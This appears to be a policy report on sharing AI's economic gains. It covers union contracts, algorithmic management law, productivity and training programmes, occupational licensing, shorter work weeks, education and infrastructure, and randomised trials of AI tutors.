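| Film and television actors, July 2026 to June 2030 | Notify and bargain with the union before casting an AI-generated performer in a human role | Use one if it adds "significant additional value" |
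| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, October 2024 to September 2030 | Keep out fully automated terminals; add staff when they bring in more semi-automated cranes | Install semi-automated cranes under agreed staffing rules |

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got the most detailed terms. Its contract calls an AI-generated performer a "synthetic" if it looks like a real person but is not recognisable as any particular one and is not voiced by a human. A studio that wants to use a synthetic in a role a human could play must show that it adds significant value, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If the studio breaks these rules, an arbitrator can award the union more than the actor's fee. This last term is the main deterrent, because if damages could never exceed the fee, a studio would lose nothing by breaking the rules and paying later.

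The union had been expected to ask for more. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studios refused a proposed "Tilly Tax", named after an AI-generated actress, under which a production would have paid into a fund what a human actor would have earned. That would have been a private automation tax, and easier to define than one written by a finance ministry, because two parties who know the industry would have had to define only one kind of substitute. The compromise leaves "significant additional value" undefined. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, is counting on that uncertainty, and on roughly a month of bargaining before filming could start, to deter studios. The compromise also seems not to cover a studio that gives an AI-generated face the voice of a human actor.

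Another clause bars studios from using a performer's digital replica during a strike if the performer would have had the right to refuse the work. This protects the union's power to win the other terms, because actors have much less to bargain with if studios can keep filming with their replicas. The same would be true of striking programmers whose AI agents kept working.

Both unions got little more than information on training data. Studios that license performances or scripts to train commercial AI must give notice and discuss payment if asked. People close to the writers' negotiations told TheWrap that the studios did not want to set any payment for such licences in this round. The 2025 contracts for commercials went further, with the first restrictions SAG-AFTRA had won on training generative AI on its members' work. A 2025 agreement for television animation required producers to bargain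 over any synthetic voice, even one for a talking animal. Members approved a new four-year animation contract in October 2026.

The new film and television terms are only months old, and no study has measured how any of these clauses affects the number of jobs. Andrew Dalton (2026) of the Associated Press reported that more than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved their contract, but only about 19 percent of those eligible voted. A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so an AI company that sells video directly to viewers, or a studio in another country, can use any number of synthetic performers. The Writers Guild says that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of writing jobs.

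The effect of automation on jobs can be hard to judge even with years of data, as it has been at West Coast ports. Dockers there accepted automated terminals in 2008, and two opened in Los Angeles and Long Beach. A study for the employers by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry (2022) found that paid hours at the two terminals rose by 31.5 percent between 2015 and 2021, more than twice as fast as at the others. The Economic Roundtable, in a report for the dockers' union the same year, calculated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both findings can be right, because the automated terminals handled more containers with fewer hours for each one. The dispute is over how much of the extra cargo would have come without automation.

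### Software that manages people

The OECD defines algorithmic management as the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work that a human manager used to oversee, as MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains. In the OECD's 2024 survey of more than 6,000 managers, around 90 percent of American managers reported that their company used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. Some of these tools only draw up rotas, while others track a worker's keystrokes, location or tone of voice.

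Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples of workers under electronic monitoring and found no improvement in performance on average, and slightly more stress. The average hides differences between systems. One that tells a driver about his harsh braking may help, while one that counts his toilet breaks probably doesn't. Employers may also buy monitoring software for reasons other than output, for example to pay workers less because they no longer need high wages to motivate good behaviour.

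The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in all according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026). If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about their automated systems and let them contest significant decisions. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and platforms may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations.

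If a platform wants to suspend 10,000 accounts a month and a human reviewer needs 15 minutes to decide each case, the reviews take 2,500 hours and cost €75,000 a month at €30 an hour. This is little for a large platform, but the cost falls if the software flags fewer innocent people, so developers have some reason to make it more accurate. It is cheaper, however, to cut each review to one minute. The directive's value therefore depends on inspectors and courts refusing to accept a one-minute check as human review.

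Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so in time, including Italy, Slovakia and Estonia (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Even good national laws may leave some decisions out of reach. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on Upwork and Taskrabbit who receive fewer and fewer invitations. Their accounts stay open, but they rank lower in searches. Neither they nor a regulator can easily see why, so there is no decision to contest.

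Spain is the best early test of the employment rule because its law has presumed since 2021 that delivery couriers are employees. Deliveroo left the country that year. Its rival Glovo kept most couriers self-employed, incurred large fines, and announced only in December 2024 that it would hire them. The law eventually changed the terms of work at Glovo, the largest platform, but this took more than three years and did not make the platforms redesign their software.

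American states have mostly considered narrower rules. California has required warehouses since 2022 to disclose their work quotas and has banned quotas that leave no time for rest breaks. In 2025 its legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on software, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. New York added a box to the form that large employers must file before mass layoffs, asking whether AI or automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 none of the about 160 companies that had filed since the change, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it. Perhaps AI caused few of those layoffs, but companies also have good reason not to tick the box, since they would face bad publicity and nobody checks their answers. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed similar reporting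 nationwide in November 2025. Their bill would give economists useful data if companies answered honestly, but it would not by itself change which AI systems employers buy.

### Norms, and why they break down

Some companies share their profits with staff because their managers think they should. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire, 2022) compared American and Danish companies before and after a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without. Within five years, wages were 6 percent lower in the American companies and 3 percent lower in the Danish ones than they would otherwise have been, while output, investment and employment grew no faster. The new managers had stopped sharing gains that their predecessors had shared. If norms can lower pay by that much, they may well affect whether companies choose tools that assist workers or tools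 that replace them.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a formal model to show how competition wears such norms down. Suppose ten companies' workers are also their customers. Replacing a worker with AI saves her employer $10,000 a year, but she then spends $30,000 less on the ten companies' products. Her employer bears only a tenth of that loss, $3,000, so it gains $7,000 by dismissing her, while the ten companies together lose $20,000. If each does the same, all of them end up worse off. In the model, a company automates when the number of companies exceeds the total loss divided by its own saving, which is three here. A monopolist would keep the worker. Lower wages shrink the saving and can stop the automation, but each company still ignores the same share of the loss.

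The example exaggerates the damage in a real economy. Dismissed workers often find other jobs, owners spend or invest some of what they save, and companies sell mostly to people employed elsewhere. But its logic explains why a voluntary promise not to replace staff is harder to keep for a company with many rivals than for one with few. It also explains why actors and dockers sought contracts that covered all the big employers at once. A studio is less likely to resent paying human actors if every other major studio pays them too.

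Professional codes hold up better because they are backed by licensing. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to check what AI tools produce and, if they charge by the hour, to bill only for the time they work. Courts have since fined many lawyers for filing briefs that cited invented cases, and a lawyer can also be disbarred. A radiologist who signed reports without reading them would run a similar risk. Such codes protect careful professionals from being undercut by careless colleagues. They can also protect the profession from cheaper and better competition, so patients should not have to take doctors' word for which checks are necessary.

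Human authorship survives partly because copyright gives studios a financial reason to hire writers, apart from any union clause. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author, so a studio that released a film generated entirely by AI might be unable to stop others from copying it. That incentive weakens if a little human work is enough to claim copyright, because a studio could then hire one writer to revise an AI draft. Readers have even less protection. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" label for books in 2025, but it relies on writers to tell the truth, and buyers cannot check.

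Employers' own pledges have the weakest record. In 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies in the Business Roundtable declared that they would serve workers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita later examined the signatories' governance rules and found that most had made no substantive changes. IBM was famous for going decades without layoffs, but gave up the practice in the early 1990s when it lost billions of dollars.

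Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Ohio, has kept a similar promise to its longer-serving American workers since 1958. The promise costs the company less than it might seem, because in a slump it can cut hours, move people to other jobs and pay smaller bonuses, which normally make up a large part of workers' income. An employer that promised to introduce AI without layoffs would need some similar flexibility to keep its word when orders fell. Workers would also need a way to hold it to the promise, such as a contract that a union could enforce.

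## Productivity policy and the spread of AI through the economy

Buying a new AI tool rarely produces many gains for an employer to share with its staff. AI is a general-purpose technology: most industries can use it, and it makes further inventions possible. Such technologies tend to raise productivity only after a delay, because companies have to reorganise their work around them. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned workplaces in Europe got more output from computers than workplaces owned by other multinationals. They traced most of the difference to how the American companies hired, promoted and rewarded people.

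Because few companies reorganise well, a small group pulls ahead. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal of the OECD (2016) found that between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew 2.8 percent a year at the most productive companies in each industry and 0.6 percent a year at the rest. Over the twelve years, that amounts to growth of about 39 percent for the leaders and 7 percent for the others.

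Productivity policy tries to help lagging companies by spreading tools and methods that already exist, while research policy pays people to discover or invent new things.

### Experiment stations and county agents

The United States funded farm research first and then programs to teach farmers new methods. The Hatch Act of 1887 paid for agricultural experiment stations, mostly at state colleges, to test seeds, soils and feeds. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 added extension agents, who worked in the counties and demonstrated new methods on farmers' own land.

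Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2019) used the agricultural census from 1870 to 2000 to study how agricultural research stations affected nearby farms. Land near a new station became more productive than land further away for about 20 years, and then the advantage shrank until little of it remained. They attribute the decline to extension agents, cars and telephones, which brought the stations' results to distant farms. Their data cannot separate the effect of the agents from that of the telephones, but the pattern suggests that research once helped mainly the people who lived near it.

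Yu Jin and Wallace Huffman (2016) estimated a yearly return of 67 percent on public farm research and over 100 percent on agricultural extension. Estimates this high depend heavily on how long researchers assume knowledge stays useful, but they give no reason to think extension was a worse investment than research.

Agricultural extension did less for people who worked on farms they did not own. Farm employment fell for most of the twentieth century, and much of the gain in productivity went to consumers as cheaper food. In the segregated South, extension agents worked mainly with white landowners, and the separate service for Black farmers had far less money.

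### Training managers

Economists can no longer rely on one of their most cited studies of management training, Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019). It examined a Marshall Plan programme that brought Italian managers to the United States and supplied other Italian companies with modern machines. Giorcelli reported that companies that sent managers performed better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from machines levelled off.

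The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026. In a comment on the paper, Cantoni (2026) found that the programme was much smaller than the paper had claimed, saw no sign that it was limited to five provinces, and could not locate the records of the participating companies. Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) puts the number of participants at 360 instead of 1,275. A font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of the ten document images Giorcelli had supplied contained modern digital text, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction. Until someone finds the records, the study supports no conclusion about whether training works better than machines.

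Other research on the Marshall Plan does not fill the gap. In *The Marshall Plan*, De Long and Eichengreen judged its $13 billion too small to have sped up Europe's recovery much by financing investment. They gave more credit to the conditions attached to the money, but those concerned governments' economic policies rather than factory management.

The retraction also affects how much weight to give a study of Training Within Industry, a free American programme for companies with war contracts. Between 1940 and 1945, it offered supervisors three courses, on training new workers, leading a team and improving working methods. Instructors were scarce, so 48 percent of the 11,575 companies that applied got no training and only 7 percent got all three courses. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, compared the applicants that got training with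 those that didn't. Within a year, sales at trained companies were 5.3 percent higher. After ten years, their sales were 16 percent higher and their productivity 27 percent higher. Companies that took the course on leading a team spent more on performance bonuses and had fewer strikes, so some of the gain may have reached workers.

The retraction concerns only the Italian paper. In a comment on the wartime study, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced its results and found that they held under other statistical methods. But they used data supplied by Bianchi and Giorcelli, so they checked the calculations and not the underlying records. Il Post reports that economists have since raised doubts online about more of Giorcelli's work, and that she had not replied. The wartime figures need to be checked against the archives before anyone bases a policy on them.

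In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile companies in India and compared them with other plants. The published paper puts the productivity gain at 17 percent, up from 11 percent in an earlier version. The gain came mainly from making fewer faulty goods and keeping less stock.

Eight or nine years later, the trained plants had lost about 40 percent of the improvement in their practices, according to a World Bank blog post by David McKenzie, one of the researchers. They still used noticeably more good practices than the comparison plants. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) found that the practices had spread to other plants of the same company but seldom to other companies. Where practices lapsed, managers had often left or the directors had no time. The plants ran 26.7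 percent more looms per worker but had cut their workforce by a quarter, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab.

### Advice for small factories

In 1988, Congress applied the county agent idea to industry by creating what became the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Its centres send advisers to small and medium-sized factories, which pay part of the cost. Ron Jarmin (1999) found that labour productivity grew between 3.4 and 16 percent more at client factories than at others from 1987 to 1992. Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues (2018) found faster productivity growth among clients between 2002 and 2007, most consistently at factories with fewer than 20 workers. Clients were also more likely to stay in business, which saves jobs.

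Factories choose whether to ask for advice, so those that ask may have ambitious managers who would have made improvements anyway. Both studies tried to correct for this, but they could not rule it out without random selection, and neither provides good evidence on pay.

Research on training is more informative about wages. Lorraine Dearden, Howard Reed and John Van Reenen (2006) studied British industries and found that when the share of workers receiving training rose by one percentage point, output per worker rose by about 0.6 percent and hourly pay by about 0.3 percent. *The Impact of Training on Productivity*, a study of Italian firms, points out that industry-wide estimates like these include the gains from firms learning from one another. A company that pays for training does not receive those gains, which is a reason for the public to share the cost.

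### Whether it matters who invents a technology first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries get ahead more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and became the largest economy. In the 1980s Japan overtook American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made better use of computers. Ding attributes the American success in both periods to the large number of ordinary engineers that American colleges trained. For AI, his argument favours teaching many people to adapt existing models over funding a national champion.

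Three or four historical contests are too few to rule out other explanations, such as America's huge home market and cheap raw materials. AI may differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up AI research, because an early lead could then widen before others caught up. The leading country can also withhold the technology, as the United States does with its most advanced chips. And a country that rents all its AI from abroad pays part of the gains to foreign owners.

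These objections matter most for military power and less for hospitals, which need a good enough model and staff who know how to use it. Powell and Jung see merit in a "fast follower" approach for European countries that cannot build the leading models, provided they support several kinds of AI, including open models and small ones that run on local devices.

### Who uses AI, and whether it raises their pay

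Large companies have adopted AI much faster than small ones. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 55 percent of large companies used AI in 2025, compared with 30 percent of medium-sized companies and 17 percent of those with 10 to 49 employees. Small companies also train their staff less, and few have anyone whose job is to choose software.

Governments have tried to spread AI with advice, training and money. The EU's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 sets goals for sectors such as health and education and turns existing digital advice centres into places where small companies can try AI. Britain promised in January 2026 to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030. Its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence employs engineers who build tools inside government, and its Ministry of Justice has tried placing engineers with frontline teams. Singapore pays small firms up to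 half the cost of approved software.

Access to AI does not guarantee better business results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to their revenue and profits. Owners who were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Today's models give better advice, but struggling owners still have to judge which advice to follow, and a human adviser might help them more than another AI subscription.

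Little of the productivity gain from AI has reached workers' pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI affects, such as teaching, accounting and programming, and linked their answers to official pay records. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average changes larger than 1 percent, and estimated that 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain showed up in pay. For someone who earns $50,000, a 3 percent saving is worth $1,500 a year, and the worker would receive $45 to $105 of it.

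The Danish data run only to 2024, before AI agents could complete a day's programming on their own, so the gains are probably larger now. But larger gains may not reach workers either. Powell and Jung cite 2026 research by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, which found that work can become more intense instead.

### Adoption without a purpose

IPPR, which wants governments to direct AI toward public goals, objects that governments promoting AI adoption rarely consider what people adopt it for. Powell and Jung complain that European governments judge their success by investment and the growth of the AI sector, and treat socially valuable uses as case studies. Some British projects held up as examples are modest, such as software that sorts responses to public consultations or converts text to British spelling. Powell and Jung also cite a government finding that companies use AI mostly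 where it is easy to do so.

Powell and Jung give the example of public health, where services already fail to reach many disadvantaged people, so adding AI to those services would mostly help the patients they reach now. They want a plan for each sector that fixes such obstacles first. In some sectors the obstacle is uncertainty over who is liable for a mistake, and a clear standard could make adoption faster and safer.

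The criticism applies to programmes that count only users. But organisations also learn from easy uses, and a ministry cannot always know which dull tasks waste nurses' time. Engineers who work in the hospital can find out, which is why Powell and Jung want many more of them there. Any adoption grant could be improved at little cost by requiring the applicant to name the problem it wants to solve and report a year later whether it solved it.

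### Licences

Licensing rules sometimes prevent workers from using AI where it would help most. About a fifth of American workers need a government licence to do their job. A trainee aircraft mechanic, for example, must work under a certified one until they have enough experience to take the federal exams, however good their software is. Acemoglu and colleagues propose loosening such rules so that workers with AI tools can take on more expert tasks. Without such changes, a nurse with a tool that would let her treat new kinds of patients can only use it to save time on the kinds she already treats.

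American states differ in whether nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, may treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Comparing states, Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent but did not detectably reduce infant mortality.

The evidence from emergency rooms is less reassuring. David Chan and Yiqun Chen (2022) studied American veterans' hospitals, where chance largely determined whether a nurse practitioner or a doctor treated a patient. Patients who saw nurse practitioners stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. Still, many nurse practitioners did better than many doctors.

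The case for loosening limits on what nurses may treat is strong for routine care and weaker for emergencies, where an unusual diagnosis is easy to miss. AI might close part of the gap between nurses and doctors, but a nurse without the training to spot a rare disease may also miss the software's mistakes. A state could let nurses with a particular tool treat a short list of conditions, compare their patients' results with those of doctors' patients, and extend the list if the results match. Doctors should help set the standard for this comparison but not decide it alone, because they would lose income if the nurses met it.

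Law is slowly moving in the same direction. Since 2021, Arizona has licensed "legal paraprofessionals" to represent clients in matters such as divorce and minor criminal charges. Washington State, which pioneered a similar licence, decided in 2020 to stop issuing it because few people had applied and it was expensive to run. Capable AI could make such a licence more attractive by letting each holder handle more clients.

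### Productivity bargaining

Workers have more reason to help with reorganisation if they know in advance what they will get from it. In productivity bargaining, a union accepts specific changes to working methods in return for specific rewards, as the West Coast dockers did in 1960. The same year, Esso signed a similar agreement at its Fawley oil refinery in southern England. Pay rose by about 40 percent over two years, and in return the unions let craftsmen do some of each other's work, gave up the craftsmen's helpers, and accepted far less overtime.

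Other British employers copied the idea, but it lost much of its meaning in the later 1960s, when the government limited pay rises and exempted productivity deals. Employers and unions then had a reason to sign deals that changed little. An AI agreement would need a measure that both sides could check. Suppose AI lets an insurance office settle its 10,000 weekly claims in 10 percent fewer hours. The contract could give staff half of the saved wages if independent checks show no rise in wrongly rejected claims.

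### Shorter hours

Staff could also take the gain as shorter hours. In the insurance office, a 10 percent saving would shorten a 40-hour week to 36 hours without reducing output or pay. OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 included trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 to make 32 hours the standard American workweek within four years.

The largest British trial of a four-day week ran for six months in 2022 at 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers. Pay stayed the same, and companies could arrange the shorter week as they liked. Their revenue rose by 1.4 percent on average, staff were less likely to leave, and 56 of the organisations kept the shorter week afterwards. Actual hours fell from 38 to 34 a week, which is less than a full working day.

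Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) combined trials of a shorter working week in six countries, comparing 2,896 workers at 141 organisations with 285 workers at 12 companies that made no change. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved, with the largest changes among people whose hours fell most. But the organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones where a shorter week was easiest, and the workers reported their own wellbeing while hoping to keep their extra day off.

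A law shortening the working week would also apply to employers who did not volunteer. In 1982 France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz (2002) found that people who had worked 40 hours were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs than similar people who already worked slightly less. The cut had made hourly labour more expensive before companies had become more productive.

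Full pay for 32 hours instead of 40 raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent, so output per hour must rise by the same amount to leave the employer no worse off. The 3 percent of working time that Danish workers saved equals a little over one hour of a 40-hour week. An office can also turn saved time into a free Friday more easily than a hospital ward can, because somebody has to be on the ward at night. A hospital that cut its nurses' weeks from 40 hours to 32 would need a quarter more nurses to staff the same shifts, even if software helped them write their notes faster.

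## Education, care, connectivity and income security as social infrastructure

Schools, care services, networks and safety nets affect who gains from AI. They let more people use a technology, change which skills are plentiful, employ people in work that software cannot do, and cushion the losses of people whose jobs disappear. For example, a hospital that wanted to shorten its nurses' week could hire the extra nurses only if colleges had trained enough of them.

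Wider access and a different supply of skills can steer technology because both change who inventors can sell to. If a country trains 50,000 nurses in basic ultrasound instead of 10,000, software that guides them has five times as many potential users. Income security mostly shares risk. Unemployment benefits help a laid-off translator but give developers no reason to build a different tool, although they may make voters more willing to accept the existing one.

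### High schools and the race with technology

From 1910 to 1940, the share of American youths enrolled in secondary school rose from 18 to 71 percent, and the share who graduated rose from 9 to 51 percent, according to Goldin and Katz's *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (2011). They calculated that attendance and child labour laws explain at most 5 percent of the rise in enrolment. Most of the rise came from towns that built schools with local taxes and from families who saw that offices paid high school graduates well. The expansion then narrowed the pay gap between graduates and people who had left school early.

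Not everyone shared in the benefits of America's high school expansion. In *How America Graduated from High School*, Goldin (1994) found little schooling in places where industries hired teenagers and where many immigrants had settled. Southern states provided few high schools for Black teenagers. Farming states with little manufacturing paid to educate workers who later moved elsewhere.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between education, which supplies skilled workers, and technology, which raises demand for them. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, express it in one equation:

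ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(L_S / L_U)]

Here w_S and w_U are the pay of college-educated and less educated workers, L_S and L_U are the numbers of each, and D is employers' relative demand for the college-educated. Autor and colleagues estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, is about 1.62. At that value, a 10 percent rise in the relative number of college-educated workers lowers their relative pay by about 6 percent.

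| Period | Growth in relative supply of college-educated workers, percent a year | Growth in relative demand, percent a year | Change in their relative pay, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1979 | 3.07 | 2.72 | −0.22 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

The demand figures are calculated from the other two columns using the equation. Workers with at least a college degree earned about 49 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 96 percent more in 2017. Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the difference in how this wage gap changed between this period and the previous forty years to slower growth in the number of college-educated workers, and the rest to faster growth in demand for them.

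Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* (2020) argues that explaining inequality as a race between education and technology leaves out unions and the relative power of workers and employers. Autor and colleagues partly agree, crediting strong unions and government pressure for much of the narrowing in the 1940s. They also found that the rising return to college explains 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017, when pay diverged mostly among graduates, a trend that sending more people to college would do little to change.

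Education can also influence which technologies companies choose. In the 1970s Norway opened new colleges in several municipalities. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2023), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, found that skilled workers' pay rose in those places even though their numbers had grown, and that companies there invested more in research and development. In Acemoglu's model, having more skilled workers likewise leads to the invention of more tools designed for them. But the Norwegian towns sell much of their output elsewhere, so producing more hardly lowers its price. If a whole country rapidly increased its number of graduates, their pay might fall.

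It is harder to say which skills a government should make plentiful now. Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a brief from the campaign group Economic Security Project, cites payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations. A student who starts a four-year degree now will finish in 2030 or later. A nurse can complete an ultrasound course in weeks, so there is less risk that AI will have made the skill less valuable by the time the course ends.

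### Electricity and the Tennessee Valley

In the early 1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to build dams, power lines and roads in one of the country's poorest regions. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compared the valley with regions where Congress considered similar authorities but never approved them.

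The TVA region gained many farm jobs but lost those gains when the subsidies ended, while its gains in factory jobs kept growing long afterward. Factories paid better than farms, so incomes in the valley rose.

The result was less impressive for the country as a whole. Kline and Moretti estimate that the dams, roads and power lines raised national manufacturing productivity by more than the programme cost, but that the valley's productivity gains from companies clustering together came at the expense of other regions. The reservoirs also forced roughly 15,000 families to move, and tenant farmers, who owned no land, received little compensation.

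Farms elsewhere got power mainly through cooperatives that borrowed cheaply from the Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini (2020) found that electrification raised farm employment and rural property values, and that counties connected early grew faster for decades. In Kenya, by contrast, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram (2020) offered randomly chosen rural households subsidised connections and found little measurable economic benefit in the following years. Many of those households could not afford appliances, whereas in the 1930s American government agencies had lent people money for appliances as well as power lines.

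### School internet and India's digital systems

From 1998 the American E-Rate programme paid between 20 and 90 percent of schools' internet costs, with the largest discounts for schools in poor areas. Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan (2006) studied California's public schools and estimated that by 2000 the subsidy had increased the number of connected classrooms by about 66 percent. Urban schools and those with many Black and Hispanic pupils responded most. But they found no measurable effect on test scores, at least in the programme's first years.

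Home internet may have widened the gap between students from richer and poorer families. Lisa Dettling, Sarena Goodman and Jonathan Smith (2018) found that broadband raised American students' scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, mainly among those from better-off families.

India built digital identity and payment systems that nearly every adult could use. Since 2010 it has given more than a billion people Aadhaar numbers, which are linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Since 2016 its Unified Payments Interface has let people send money by phone between accounts at different banks, usually for free. Shopkeepers and street vendors can take digital payments without buying a card terminal. A non-profit company set up by Indian banks owns the network, but two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle about four-fifths of the transactions.

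Digital identity has been a less reliable way to reach the poor. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran two large randomised trials of biometric identification in Indian welfare programmes. In Andhra Pradesh, smartcards delivered wages from public works faster and reduced theft. In Jharkhand, officials required people to give a fingerprint to collect subsidised food. That alone did not reduce theft, and households that had not already registered an ID lost 10 percent of their benefits. Later reforms did reduce theft, but many more people entitled to the food went without it.

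### Access to AI as a public service

Some advocates argue that governments should treat access to AI, like literacy or electricity, as necessary for taking part in the economy. A government could offer a public AI service that competes with private ones. It could run its own model, as Swiss universities have shown is possible with Apertus, or buy subscriptions in bulk. Estonia's AI Leap programme took the second approach, setting out in 2025 to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to commercial AI and to train their teachers to use it.

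Buying AI subscriptions for ten million adults at $10 a month would cost $1.2 billion a year. It would enlarge the market for existing products, so it would do little to change the technology's direction. AI companies have an obvious interest in the idea. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which proposes ways to spread AI's benefits, also offers researchers up to $1 million in credits for the company's own models. A public service would do more to steer AI if it offered something the market neglects, such as tutoring in a minority language or agency-backed advice on public benefits.

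A utility can connect a house to electricity in a day, but learning to read takes years with a teacher. Recent trials of AI tutors suggest that bringing AI into schools is more like teaching literacy than supplying electricity.

### What the AI tutor trials found

Researchers usually report learning gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Three randomised trials released in 2026 had very different results: Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, from Sierra Leone; Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, from Tennessee; and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, from the University of Maryland. A fourth trial, Li, Bray and colleagues' *Instructor-designed AI improves learning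 in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), contradicts the Maryland result.

| Trial | Students | How they got the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, for eight weeks | Teachers planned and led lessons around it | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in maths at 18 schools, for two years | A button beside exercises in supervised sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
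| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates, for one semester | A link on the course website | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students over three semesters | Instructors designed tools for their own classes | +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each lesson, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About 69 percent of pupils spent at least 12 hours on these lessons. The estimated gain is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. By Google's figures, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06.

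In Tennessee, 96 percent of pupils tried the AI tutor, Khanmigo, at least once. But the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for the same practice website without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, whose organisation makes the tutor, emphasises a more favourable figure, an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That figure covers the whole programme, so it does not isolate the effect of the AI either. By either figure, the software is good value at about $15 per pupil per year. Good human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars.

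The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations came from harm to those students, each would have lost almost two standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3 percent. With only 30 instructors in the trial, the two groups of instructors may have differed in some other way. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students rather than give them answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, but good evidence that few students use one just because a university provides it. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

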